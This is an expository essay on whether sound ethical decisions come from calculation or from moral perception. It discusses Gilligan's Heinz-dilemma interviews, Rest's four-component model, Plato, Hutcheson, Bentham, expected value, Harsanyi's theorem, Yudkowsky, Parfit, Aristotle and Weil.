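# Calculation and moral perception in ethical decisions

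## What the question asks

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people make good ethical decisions. One view is that people measure and weigh what is at stake, then work out an answer. Plato's Socrates wished for an art of measurement that would do this. Another view is that people see what a particular situation calls for, and that calculation cannot provide this perception. Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the developed capacity to judge well what to do in particular cases. Psychologists joined the argument in the twentieth century, when they wanted to measure how moral thinking develops and so had to decide what good moral thinking looks like.

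### Jake and Amy

One of the best-known cases in that psychological literature comes from Carol Gilligan (2005), in *Images of Relationship*, a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. Amy and Jake were bright, articulate eleven-year-olds in the same sixth-grade class. Amy wanted to be a scientist, and Jake preferred English to maths. An interviewer gave each of them a dilemma that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had devised to measure moral development. A man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. Should Heinz steal it?

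Jake called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans", and he was sure that Heinz should steal the drug. He said that a life is worth more than money. The druggist could make his thousand dollars later from rich people with cancer, but Heinz couldn't get his wife back, because people are all different. Jake expected a judge to agree, and he thought that laws have mistakes.

Amy thought Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she reasoned, he might go to jail, and then his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more of it. She wanted the people involved to talk, because she thought that if the druggist saw what his refusal would do, he would hand over the drug and let Heinz pay later. As the interviewer kept repeating the questions, Amy's answers grew shorter and less confident.

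Kohlberg's scale has six stages, which run from self-interest through social convention to principles of justice. Jake's answers scored as a mixture of stages three and four, and Amy's as a mixture of two and three. Gilligan thinks that the scorers misunderstood Amy. The interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act, but Amy assumed that he must do something and was considering whether he should *steal*. Her answer looked like a failure to reason because the scale fitted the logic of Jake's.

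Gilligan also says that she chose the pair to show a problem of interpretation and not "to exemplify sex differences per se". Readers can easily miss this warning because the same chapter goes on to compare the violent imagery in stories by male and female students. Test scores give some reason to heed it. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) reviewed twenty-five years of results from the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice test based on Kohlberg's interview. Sex explained less than half of one per cent of the variation in scores, and education was 250 times more powerful as a predictor. The test gives people a list of considerations to rate, so it can't show whether boys and girls would frame a dilemma differently on their own. But the results do count against treating Amy's lower score as typical of girls.

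The same authors also object that Kohlberg's interview gave people credit only for what they could explain and defend aloud. Someone might see very well what a situation calls for but be bad at saying why.

### Two senses of "mathematical"

Jake's remark about maths conflates two things, the first of which is deduction. Jake ranks life above property, notices that the two conflict here, and deduces the answer. He mentions a thousand dollars, but his answer doesn't depend on the figure, and presumably he would have said the same about two thousand. According to Rest and colleagues, many philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s expected to solve every moral problem by deduction from a single foundational principle, once they had settled on the right one. One candidate was the greatest good for the greatest number, which involves amounts. Another was Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people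 to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow and involves no amounts.

The other sense of calculation is quantification. Someone who quantified Heinz's problem would estimate the chances that the drug works and that Heinz goes to jail, put a value on each outcome, multiply each value by its probability, and add the results. Jake doesn't do this when he reasons about Heinz. In this report, calculation means explicit reasoning that assigns quantities to outcomes or claims and combines them by a stated rule.

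Jake comes closer on a later question. Asked how to choose when responsibility to oneself conflicts with responsibility to others, he answers that you go about one-fourth to the others and three-fourths to yourself. Gilligan calls this a formula, but Jake never explains where the fractions come from or what they are fractions of.

Amy answers the same question by saying that it depends on the situation. She then suggests asking which choice "will make everybody happier", which is closer than anything Jake says to what the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wanted people to add up. In the Heinz case, too, Amy rather than Jake traces the consequences that a calculation would need to include, such as the jail term, the wife's relapse and the missing second dose. The two children are therefore poor examples of calculation and moral perception. Jake reasons from a ranking without measuring anything, while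 Amy both predicts outcomes and notices things about these particular people, such as the wife's continuing need for her husband.

What Amy notices illustrates the rival idea, moral perception. This means noticing the morally relevant features of a particular situation and seeing what they call for, without inferring it from a principle.

### Moral competence

Neither interview shows whether Jake or Amy is good at making moral decisions, since each child only gave an opinion about an imaginary man. Moral competence is the ability to reach and act on right decisions reliably and for relevant reasons. One right answer is weak evidence of it, because even a person who always sides with whoever spoke last will sometimes be right.

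Some older definitions include more than this. Kohlberg's, which the *Psychometric evaluation of the Ethical Caring Competency Scale in nursing* quotes, requires that the decisions rest on "internal principles". That settles much of the two camps' dispute in advance, because a person who decided by perception alone would not meet the definition, however well she decided.

Competence also differs from good will. In *Moral Incompetence*, Adam Morton (2006) describes a professor, Ruth, who has to tell a graduate student, Sam, that he has passed his oral exam but that the department doubts he can do research. Sam needs to hear it, and Ruth wants to be kind. She tells him bluntly, sees his distress, assures him that he'll get strong letters for law school, and then has to leave to teach a class. Sam falls into a dangerous depression. If this happened once, it would be bad luck, but Morton asks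 the reader to suppose that it keeps happening to Ruth and that she never finds out, because she is too sure of her intentions to look at the results.

Ruth tends to go wrong in one sort of situation, when she has to balance a person's interests against an official duty, but she isn't unkind, unjust or cowardly. Teresa, another of Morton's examples, errs in the opposite direction. She withdraws her application for a promotion out of sympathy for a colleague who wants it, though she herself may have children to support and no second chance. She is generous, but she has chosen badly, because she ought to care about her own life too.

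Morton compares moral competence to riding a unicycle, which depends on making balance, timing and strength work together. Some people with good balance can't do it, and some with ordinary balance can. Moral competence likewise combines imagining other people's situations, predicting consequences, managing complicated information and knowing one's own motives. Morton doesn't think there is a special moral faculty that Ruth and Teresa lack. He thinks moral competence comes in degrees and nobody has it completely.

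He describes two ways of building it up. A person can collect remembered cases and learn to spot which of them resembles the present one, or collect labels and principles and learn to construct new ones that fit. Neither requires numbers. Both can fail at the same early point, because someone relying on cases must first see the resemblance, and someone relying on principles must first recognise that what she is about to do is, for example, deception and not persuasion.

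### Where calculation could help

The psychologist James Rest gave a more systematic account, dividing moral action into four components: sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. In *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008), Muriel Bebeau, who worked with Rest and taught ethics to dentists for decades, describes four matching failures, any one of which is enough to spoil the act. People may miss the moral problem, see it but talk themselves into a bad answer, know the right answer but put their income or employer first, or mean to do the right thing but lose their nerve or go about it ineptly.

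Calculation belongs mainly to judgement, where a person compares the available courses of action and decides which is most justifiable. It might help somewhat with sensitivity, which for Rest included awareness of how each course would affect people, because arithmetic can reveal effects too spread out for anyone to notice. It might also help with the planning that he included under character, but a correct total does not give anyone the will to act on it. Somebody also has to notice a problem before there is anything to calculate. Daniel Lapsley, in a chapter on Rest's model, points out that real quandaries are seldom as neatly arranged as hypothetical ones, and that deliberation starts with interpreting the situation. Kohlberg's interviewer had already done that interpreting for Jake.

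Amy believes the druggist hasn't grasped what his refusal means, which would be a failure of sensitivity. A more cynical reader will say he fully understands it and prefers the money, which would be a failure of motivation. Better calculation would not obviously correct either failure.

The evidence on how separate the four components are in practice is suggestive but rough. Bebeau reports that Di You, a doctoral student, tested 120 dental students and found correlations between measures of the four ranging from .004 to .26. Even at .26, one score accounts for only about seven per cent of the variation in another. One of the measures is a sensitivity test in which students hear a recorded drama from a dental practice and respond aloud as the dentist. Raters score whether the students recognised the issues and ignore the quality of their solutions. Noisy measures also produce low correlations,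 so the components may be more closely related than You's figures suggest. Among nursing students in mainland China, the *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the ethical decision-making competence scale* also found four factors that match Rest's, but motivation and action correlated at .726.

Bebeau studied forty-one practitioners whom a licensing board had disciplined, and thirty-eight of them fell short on at least one component. That number would be more informative alongside the figure for dentists with clean records, since anyone who takes five tests has five chances to do badly. All eight dentists who had done specialist work below a specialist's standard scored acceptably on sensitivity and poorly on judgement. Bebeau interpreted some cases of insurance fraud that looked like greed as the result of an unlimited sense of responsibility. In these cases the dentist had cheated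 the insurer to get a patient treated, so more feeling for the patient would not have helped.

Perception also has limits on this scheme. It fits sensitivity best. Its defenders would extend it to judgement, and some would extend it to motivation too, because they think whoever sees a need clearly is already moved by it. Even then, a person needs more than perception to make a workable plan.

### What makes an act right and how to decide

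"Calculation" can also refer to either a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide what to do. Act-utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Critics had called it unworkable in practice, and Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that their complaint was about a decision procedure, whereas the theory gives a criterion of rightness.

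The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* uses investing as an everyday parallel. An investment's total return determines how good it is, but that doesn't mean investors should try to estimate the return on every share. Many will do better to buy an index fund, which holds a slice of the whole market, and leave it alone. These investors fully accept total return as the criterion, though they hardly ever think about it.

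The same can happen in ethics. A utilitarian can believe that the total of good and harm determines whether Heinz's theft is right, and still advise Heinz not to calculate it, because a desperate man will estimate badly. Conversely, an executor may believe that she owes three heirs equal shares simply because she promised, and still use a calculator to divide the estate. Whether morality is at bottom a matter of amounts and whether people should calculate are therefore separate questions, and an argument about one doesn't settle the other.

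### Three questions

The question "Does deciding well require mathematics or sight?" is too broad to answer because it combines at least three questions, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether calculation is necessary is a question about procedures. The claim worth arguing about is that some decisions can't reliably go well unless somebody calculates. The obvious candidate is a health minister's decision about how to divide a budget between two vaccines, because nobody can see just by looking at the two programmes which will save more people. The broader claim is that every good decision requires calculation. A single competent person who settles something well without quantities would refute it, and private life seems full of such people. Ruth's talk with Sam, for example, didn't call for any calculation.

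Whether perception is sufficient is a different question from the first. People can also use rules, advice, deduction like Jake's and the conversation that Amy recommended, so perception could fall short in cases where calculation would add nothing.

The question is whether calculation or moral perception is more reliable, and for which decisions. A method's reliability is the rate at which it leads to right decisions across the cases in which people use it. Measuring that rate requires a criterion for right decisions, and the parties disagree about the criterion. This is a serious difficulty, but some decisions are right or wrong by every plausible criterion. Others are mistakes by people's own standards, as when a choice changes with a detail that they themselves call irrelevant. Morton suggests a looser test, whether the agent and the others involved would accept the decision when they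 look back on it. Even then, a rate applies only to particular people using a method on a particular set of cases. Ruth's way of giving bad news, for example, might work well enough with students who half expect it.

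## The case for calculation

People who defend calculation mostly argue that it is reliable. They think people predictably misjudge how much is at stake, so anyone who keeps track of the amounts will go wrong less often. The argument is at least as old as Plato, who has Socrates make it.

### Plato's art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates examines most people's excuse that they often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He asks what they mean by a bad pleasure. Too much food or drink is pleasant at the time, and they call it bad only because it later brings illness and poverty. They call surgery good, though it hurts, because it brings health. Socrates thinks the only reason they can give for calling these later results good or bad is that they bring further pleasure or pain.

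If they accept that, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and the excuse that a man did what was bad because pleasure overcame him becomes the ridiculous claim that he did it because good overcame him. Socrates says this can only mean that the man misjudged the sizes of the good and the evil, and accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

Socrates explains the mistake by comparing it to eyesight. Things look larger close up and smaller far away, and so do pleasures. If our welfare depended on picking large objects and avoiding small ones, we would need an art of measurement to protect us from appearances, which make us change our minds and regret our choices. Since it actually depends on picking the greater pleasure and the smaller pain, Plato has Socrates conclude that the "salvation of our life" is a kind of measurement too. A practised weigher puts near and distant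 pleasures on the same scales. Socrates puts off saying what this art would consist of.

Damien Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage*, points out that the appearance in this argument isn't a belief. Someone who knows that she shouldn't eat cake before eleven sees the cake, changes her mind, eats it, and then goes back to her old opinion. On Storey's reading, the cake still looks just as good to a person who can measure, but she has stopped judging by how it looks, as people do with an optical illusion they know about.

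Scholars disagree about whether Socrates believes the hedonism in this argument, the view that pleasure is the only good. Some think he is sincere. Others think he borrows the premise from ordinary people to show them that their excuse contradicts it, and they point out that he attacks hedonism in the *Gorgias*, another of Plato's dialogues. Henry Richardson (1990), in *Measurement, Pleasure, and Practical Science in Plato's Protagoras*, calls the debate "probably interminable" and takes no side. He instead questions the assumption, shared by nearly every earlier commentator, that the dialogue's hedonism makes pleasure a single measure. A person could think that only pleasure is good and still deny that all pleasures share one scale, and Richardson finds no compelling evidence of such a scale in the dialogue.

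The argument about distance doesn't depend on hedonism, since someone who cares about lives saved or years of health can also give too much weight to the near ones. But it applies only to mistakes about amounts. Ruth, Morton's professor, hurt her student because she failed to notice how he would take the news, not because she overrated a nearby good.

### Hutcheson's formulas

The Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson advertised "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality" on the title page of *An inquiry into the original of our ideas of beauty and virtue* (1725). He believed that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence as naturally as they enjoy a tune.

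Hutcheson thought people already settle moral disputes by weighing consequences. His example was Britain's quarrel over whether subjects may resist a ruler who violates their privileges. He wrote that sensible people on both sides were arguing about whether universal submission would do more harm than an occasional insurrection. Neither side doubted that the policy with the better overall results was the right one. He noticed the same reasoning in everyday excuses, such as defending a harsh punishment by saying that it spares many others.

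From this he concluded that when two actions give people equal amounts of happiness, the virtue of each is proportional to the number of people it reaches, and when the numbers are equal, it is proportional to the amount of happiness. Liberty Fund's *Francis Hutcheson's early formulation of the principle of "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers"* reprints the passage, in which Hutcheson adds that the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" may make up for numbers, a qualification that later utilitarians dropped. He also held that the good a gift does depends on both its size and the receiver's need. Gifts from the rich to the poor therefore add more happiness than the giver loses, while gifts from the poor to the rich are mostly foolish.

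His formulas measure the goodness of the person who acts. He wrote M for the amount of public good someone produces, B for benevolence and A for ability, and proposed

M = B × A, and therefore B = M / A.

A merchant with an ability of 100, in invented units, who does 50 units of good has a benevolence of 0.5. A servant with an ability of 4 who does 4 units of good has a benevolence of 1, which is the maximum, because nobody can do more good than she is able to. Hutcheson then corrected for self-interest. If the merchant's gift also brings him 10 units of new business, those are subtracted, and his benevolence falls to (50 − 10) / 100, or 0.4. If he had lost 10 units by giving, Hutcheson would have added them instead.

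The formulas rank the widow's mite above the rich man's donation, as most people would without them. They are less useful for choosing an action, because calculating B requires numbers for M and A, and Hutcheson gave no unit for either. Thomas Reid made this objection in 1748. Hutcheson had already removed the formulas from the fourth edition, explaining there that they had come to seem useless and that some readers disliked them. He kept the rule of proportion, but he never thought that arithmetic could replace the moral sense. In his view, people recognize through the moral sense that happiness matters, and they use arithmetic to compare amounts of it.

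### Bentham's seven dimensions

Jeremy Bentham wanted a method for legislators, who have to decide which acts to punish and how severely. Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a book he had printed in 1780 and published in 1789, listed seven features that affect the value of a pleasure or pain:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or how soon it will come
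- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that the opposite kind won't follow
- extent, the number of people it affects

A night of heavy drinking, for example, scores well on intensity, certainty and propinquity but badly on purity. If it keeps the neighbours awake, its extent also counts against it.

Bentham tells the legislator to start with one of the people an act most directly affects, add up the pleasures it will cause her, both at first and later on, and do the same for the pains. The difference between the two totals is the act's tendency for her. The legislator then repeats this for everyone else concerned and adds the results together.

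Propinquity, or nearness in time, is an odd item on Bentham's list, because Socrates had treated nearness as the source of the illusion. Bentham was thinking of how people value property. A buyer pays more for an estate that he can hold for longer, is surer of getting and will get sooner. Bentham took this as proof that his method merely described what people already do when they see their interests clearly. A century later Henry Sidgwick, also a utilitarian, sided with Socrates and thought that nearness should count only so far as it makes a pleasure more certain.

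Bentham added that nobody should expect to go through the whole process before every moral judgement, or even before every law or court ruling. It was enough to keep it in mind, and the more closely people followed it, the more exact their judgements would be. So although he wrote it as a set of instructions, he offered it mainly as a standard for decisions.

Colin McGinn, in *Mathematical Ethics*, thinks that Bentham's idea is close to common sense, since people constantly compare how much pleasure and pain an action will cause and sometimes judge one crime to be twice as bad as another. But such comparisons can fail to settle a decision. Yanick Farmer, in *Using VNM Expected Utility Theory to Facilitate the Decision Making in Social Ethics*, draws on a case study to argue that the purely verbal concepts of classical utilitarianism leave some dilemmas undecided, making the choice almost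 arbitrary. A simple example is the choice between a short, certain pleasure and a long, doubtful one. Bentham tells people to consider both duration and certainty, but listing these factors doesn't determine how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

### Expected value

For certainty, later theorists settled on multiplying by the probability, as someone who quantified Heinz's problem would. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) gives the resulting weighted average as the standard definition of expected utility. For values, the formula is

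EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where v₁ is the value of the first possible outcome, p₁ is its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a health minister can pay for one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 2 lives. The second costs the same and has a 10 per cent chance of saving 50 lives, but will otherwise save nobody. If every life counts equally, the expected value of the first is 2 lives and that of the second is 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives. The rule favours the second programme, even though it will probably save nobody.

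The minister can also use the calculation to check how far she can trust the answer. The two programmes are equal when the chance of success is 2 in 50, or 4 per cent. If her advisers' estimates range from 6 to 15 per cent, she can decide without settling their disagreement, because every estimate is above that threshold. It would be hard to find the threshold just by thinking sympathetically about the patients.

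Many people still feel that she ought to choose the safe programme and save the 2 lives. The usual answer is to imagine her making the same choice many times, with independent outcomes. In a single choice, the risky programme does better only 10 per cent of the time. Over ten choices, the safe programme saves 20 people, and the risky one saves more if it succeeds even once, which happens about 65 per cent of the time. Over a hundred choices, the risky programme saves more people about 98 per cent of the time and fewer less than 1 per cent of the time.

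In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao concedes that earlier arguments for maximising expected value don't rule out being more cautious. But each decision belongs to a larger series, and he argues that all but the most risk-averse people, looking at the whole series, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. The argument is weaker when one gamble is much larger than all the others, because the others are then too small to offset its result.

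The case can also be made with only one choice. Suppose the 52 people don't know which 2 of them the safe programme would save and which 50 would depend on the risky one. Under the safe programme, each has a 2 in 52 chance of rescue, or about 3.8 per cent. Under the risky one, each has a 50 in 52 chance of being in the larger group and then a 10 per cent chance of rescue, which comes to about 9.6 per cent. So they should all want the minister to choose the risky programme.

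Some of the reluctance may come from doubt about the numbers. One reader of *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay about why it can make sense to choose a gamble that will probably fail, commented that in a real emergency nobody could be sure that a stated 1 per cent chance was really 1 per cent. The gamble looked much better to the reader after imagining that the figure was certain. Theorists disagree about how to handle such doubts. Jonathan Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, treats probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief and sees no need for a separate category of risks whose odds are unknown. Others worry more, especially about tiny chances of enormous outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that these may dominate every decision. Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of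 the Future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The formula needs values as well as probabilities. When an act affects many people, someone has to combine its effects on each of them into one number. Bentham simply told legislators to add them up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts three fairly modest conditions must also add them up.

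His first condition is that each person's preferences among gambles are consistent in the sense John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. A consistent person can rank any two gambles, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. She treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and when she compares two gambles that share a branch, she ignores that branch. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person chooses as if she gave each outcome a number, her utility, and always picked the gamble with the highest expected utility. The second condition is that a planner who ranks gambles on everyone's behalf is consistent in the same way. The third, the Pareto condition, is that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is too. Everyone also has to agree on the probabilities.

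Harsanyi's conclusion was that the planner's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

For example, Ann and Ben can each gain either one unit of utility or nothing, and a planner tosses a fair coin under one of two schemes.

| Scheme | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Apart | Ann gains | Ben gains |
| Together | Both gain | Neither gains |

Ann and Ben each have a half chance of gaining under either scheme, so both are indifferent between the schemes. By the Pareto condition, the planner must be indifferent too. Since the planner also averages over heads and tails, the value of Ann's gain plus the value of Ben's gain must equal the value of both gaining plus the value of neither gaining. If we set the value of neither gaining at zero, the value of both gaining is the sum of the values of the two separate gains. The same argument works for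 unequal amounts, because a half chance of a gain is worth half as much as a certain gain, both to the person and to the planner.

The example also shows why an egalitarian will object to Harsanyi's conditions. The first scheme always leaves one person better off than the other, while the second always leaves them equal. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the second, but the conditions don't allow this because neither Ann nor Ben prefers it. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's demand that the planner be consistent. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but a consistent planner who doesn't mind which of them gets it can't prefer the coin toss. Harsanyi replied that people who choose for others should be at least as rational as they are in their own affairs.

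The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so Ann's could be three times Ben's. To make the weights equal, Harsanyi also had to assume that the planner is impartial and that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

Amartya Sen, in the 1970s, and later John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's use of the word "utility". In the theorem, Ann's utilities are numbers that describe her choices among gambles. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, meaning how well people's lives actually go, and Harsanyi hadn't shown that the two are the same. Suppose Ann is cautious, and her utility is the square root of her well-being. She would then be indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100, because √25 and the average of √0 and √100 are both 5. Suppose also that Ben is like her, and that a planner must choose between giving one of them 100 and the other nothing, or giving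 them 36 each. A traditional utilitarian will choose the unequal option because it has the higher total well-being, 100 against 72, but a planner who obeys Harsanyi's theorem will choose the equal one because it has the higher sum of utilities, 12 against 10.

Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take to get something show how much it matters to them, and therefore that utility in his sense measures what utilitarians care about. In 2017 Hilary Greaves gave a different reply to Sen and Weymark. Their objection depends on well-being already coming in definite amounts, which utility might fail to match. Greaves argues that the ordinary notion of well-being was never so precise. It allowed people to say that one life went better than another, but it didn't determine what would make one difference in well-being twice as large as another. She thinks choices among gambles are a reasonable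 way to settle that.

I doubt Greaves's reply could satisfy anyone with a firm independent sense of what 36 and 100 units of well-being are, but few people have that sense.

Sen and Weymark object to Harsanyi's claim that he had vindicated utilitarianism. Even if they are right, their planner still adds numbers, and the square root only changes which numbers she adds.

### "Shut up and multiply"

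Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* is an informal defence of the same habit. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, was answering Paul Gowder, who had objected that utilitarians rely on intuition as much as their opponents do. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that removing all intuitions would leave you with a rock. But people also have intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions, and he thinks these should sometimes take precedence.

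Yudkowsky separates intuitions about goals, which he thinks deserve some respect, from intuitions about means, which he considers a mess. He cites experiments on scope neglect, in which people's concern fails to rise with the number affected. In one, people gave more to save a single sick child than to save a group of eight. He doesn't think this shows that a child's rescue matters less when other children are rescued too. There are already more than a billion other children in the world, he argues, and if their good fortune doesn't make this child's rescue worth less, it would be strange if saving seven more did.

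His argument for calculation is about consistency across choices. Suppose you have $100 and can either spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives, or spend it all on one effort that saves 50,000. Someone who feels that saving 5,000 lives and saving 50,000 are worth about the same effort may well choose the five small efforts, and save 25,000 people instead of 50,000. If you care about the final total, you have to base each choice on it. He adds that the value of saving one life doesn't depend on how many other people are alive elsewhere, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one.

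These two arguments support different conclusions. The $100 example shows only that saving more lives is better than saving fewer. A person could accept that and still think that saving 50,000 lives is less than ten times as good as saving 5,000. To justify strict multiplication, Yudkowsky must also assume that each life saved adds the same value, however many others are saved. That assumption is plausible, since the fifty-thousandth person has as much to lose as the first, but it is a moral premise that arithmetic can't establish.

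Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that no amount of money is worth a human life. People who say this still drive an extra mile to save $10, which slightly raises the risk of a fatal crash. If life had absolute priority over money, money would never affect any decision, because there would always be some tiny risk to life to reduce first. He suspects that people talk this way because unconditional rules are harder to exploit. For example, a government that may torture in exceptional cases will soon find exceptions. This is a good reason to have a rule without exceptions, even for someone who thinks the values behind it can be traded off.

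He applies his slogan only to how many events there will be and how likely they are: "When lives are at stake, I shut up and multiply." He allows that the value of a single event can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, he cares about how people make music as well as how much happiness it produces.

### Uzan's moral mathematics

Elad Uzan, a philosopher at Oxford, has made a more moderate case. According to *Elad Uzan* (Paris IAS), he spent two months in Paris in late 2024 on a project that applies mathematical methods to complex moral problems. He then set out his view in "Moral mathematics", an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. A blog post mocking the essay, *The imbecility of 'Moral Mathematics'* (2025), reprints much of it.

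Uzan begins with an example in which Jane sees five people drowning on one side of a lake and one on the other, and can't reach both sides. He says she should save the five because five is more than one. He knows that this kind of reasoning irritates people. Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, once mocked moral mathematicians for having something to say about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Uzan agrees that morality can't be reduced to numbers, but he says ethics is stunted without them, because people also need to judge how much better one act is than another.

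His best examples are mistakes that Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose four people are about to rescue 100 trapped miners and don't need help. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save 10 other miners who will otherwise die. If you join, your share of the rescue is 100 divided by 5, or 20 miners, which seems better than 10. But the 100 would have survived anyway, so joining saves nobody and leaves the other 10 to die. The mistake is to calculate your share of the rescue instead of the difference you make.

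The other mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring effects too small to notice. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a barrel, and the water is then shared among a thousand thirsty wounded men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he couldn't detect, but together the pints give every man a full one. A person who asks only whether anybody will notice her pint won't contribute it. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion that such effects matter when they fall on large numbers of people, but she finds his main arguments for it highly questionable. One is that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice, but it isn't obvious what a difference in pain would be if nobody could feel it.

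Uzan's examples about money are less convincing. Bob can have £1 million for certain or an even chance of £3 million. Uzan gives the smaller prize a utility of 100 for Bob, the larger one 150, and winning nothing −50, because Bob would regret it. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50, so Bob should take the sure million. Alice needs a £2 million operation to survive, so £1 million is no use to her and she should gamble. Both answers are right, but Uzan chose the utilities to fit people whose preferences he had already described, and it is obvious without a formula that Alice should gamble. In the minister's case, the 50 lives and the 10 per cent don't depend on her preferences, and the answer isn't obvious until she multiplies.

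Uzan also imagines Beth, who shoots an armed robber in both legs when shooting one might have been enough. He thinks we can work out how much force she may use by quantifying her risk. Beth has no time to do this herself, but a court might do it afterwards and use the numbers as a criterion for judging what she did. Uzan would use expected value only when the available data support the probabilities.

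### Which decisions need arithmetic

None of these writers argues that people need arithmetic for every good decision. Bentham explicitly rejected that claim, Hutcheson left the choice of ends to the moral sense, and Yudkowsky exempts music. In a second essay, introduced in (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have*, Uzan uses Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems to suggest that deciding what is right will always be up to us. Socrates comes closest to the claim in the *Protagoras*, where he traces every wrong choice of pleasures and pains to a failure of measurement, but he never says that measuring requires numbers.

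People who reject utilitarianism can still accept the weaker claim that decisions about numbers, risks and trade-offs require arithmetic. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, reposted by The Daily Eudemon, Kieran Setiya suggests that the arithmetic of well-being may still be a vital part of ethics, even if we are allowed to put our families first and forbidden to violate some people's rights to help others. A 2019 blog essay from Oxford University Press gives a similar reason without mentioning totals: a rescuer on a pier who ignores the side where she ought to help fails to give due weight to each person's claim, and her good heart doesn't excuse her.

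Some decisions about numbers need little arithmetic, however. The same essay describes two strangers on a subway track, one of whom will die and the other of whom will lose a leg unless somebody pulls them clear. The rescuer has to see that a life matters more than a leg, but she doesn't have to know by how much. Even Jane may not need to add lives together. John Taurek argued in 1977 that she has no duty to save the larger group, because no one suffers five deaths, and that she could toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have answered him without adding. On their view, the one person's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four would have a complaint if their presence made no difference.

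This reply works for Jane because she is certain to succeed whichever way she goes. It helps the minister much less, since her larger group has only a 10 per cent chance of rescue, and matching people one against another doesn't show how far to discount their claims. Taurek's concern for each person's chances also requires arithmetic. If the 52 people don't know which group they are in, the minister must compare 2 in 52 with a tenth of 50 in 52 to find out which programme gives each of them the better chance.

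## The case for moral perception and trained judgement

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He explained that mathematics deals with abstractions, which a clever boy can understand without having seen much of the world. Practical wisdom also deals with particulars, which people get to know through years of experience.

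Aristotle illustrates mistakes about particulars with someone deciding whether to drink some water. The person may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may know this but not realise that the water in front of them is heavy. In the second case, teaching them more rules won't help.

For this reason Aristotle thought that practical wisdom depends on a kind of perception. He compared it to perceiving that the figure in front of us is a triangle, not to seeing a colour or hearing a sound. The comparison is brief and scholars argue about it, but an earlier passage in the same work helps explain it. There Aristotle likens a person deliberating to a geometer who works backwards from the figure he wants to construct until he reaches something he can draw straight away. The geometer then has to see that he can draw it and begin, because more analysis wouldn't help. On this reading, Aristotle took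 his model for perceiving what to do from geometry.

Aristotle advises people to listen to the old and experienced even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has "given them an eye".

His remark about the young shows at most that practical wisdom takes more than skill in mathematics. The health minister still needs mathematics to choose between two programmes, but the remark suggests that she or her staff must first notice which facts matter. If nobody in her office notices that the clinics are a day's walk from the villages, the estimate will leave out the villagers' missed doses, and her result will be wrong even if her arithmetic is right.

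### Attention

The French philosopher Simone Weil thought that people mostly fail to see what is in front of them because they don't know how to attend to it. In *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies* (1951), she describes a class whose teacher tells them to pay attention. The pupils frown, hold their breath and tense their muscles, and two minutes later they can't say what they were attending to.

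Weil held that real attention means suspending one's own thoughts and waiting for the object to make its impression. She thought we should keep what we already know within reach but in the background, just as a man on a mountain who looks ahead also sees the forests below without looking at them. In her view, pupils made bad translations and gave absurd answers in geometry because they had seized on an idea too soon.

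Weil thought people who are suffering need this same attention. In one legend, the Grail belongs to the first person who asks its guardian, a badly wounded king, "What are you going through?" Weil says loving one's neighbour simply means being able to ask this. It means recognising the sufferer as a person exactly like oneself, and not only as a unit in a collection or a specimen of "the unfortunate". She warns that warmth of heart, impulsiveness and pity are not enough.

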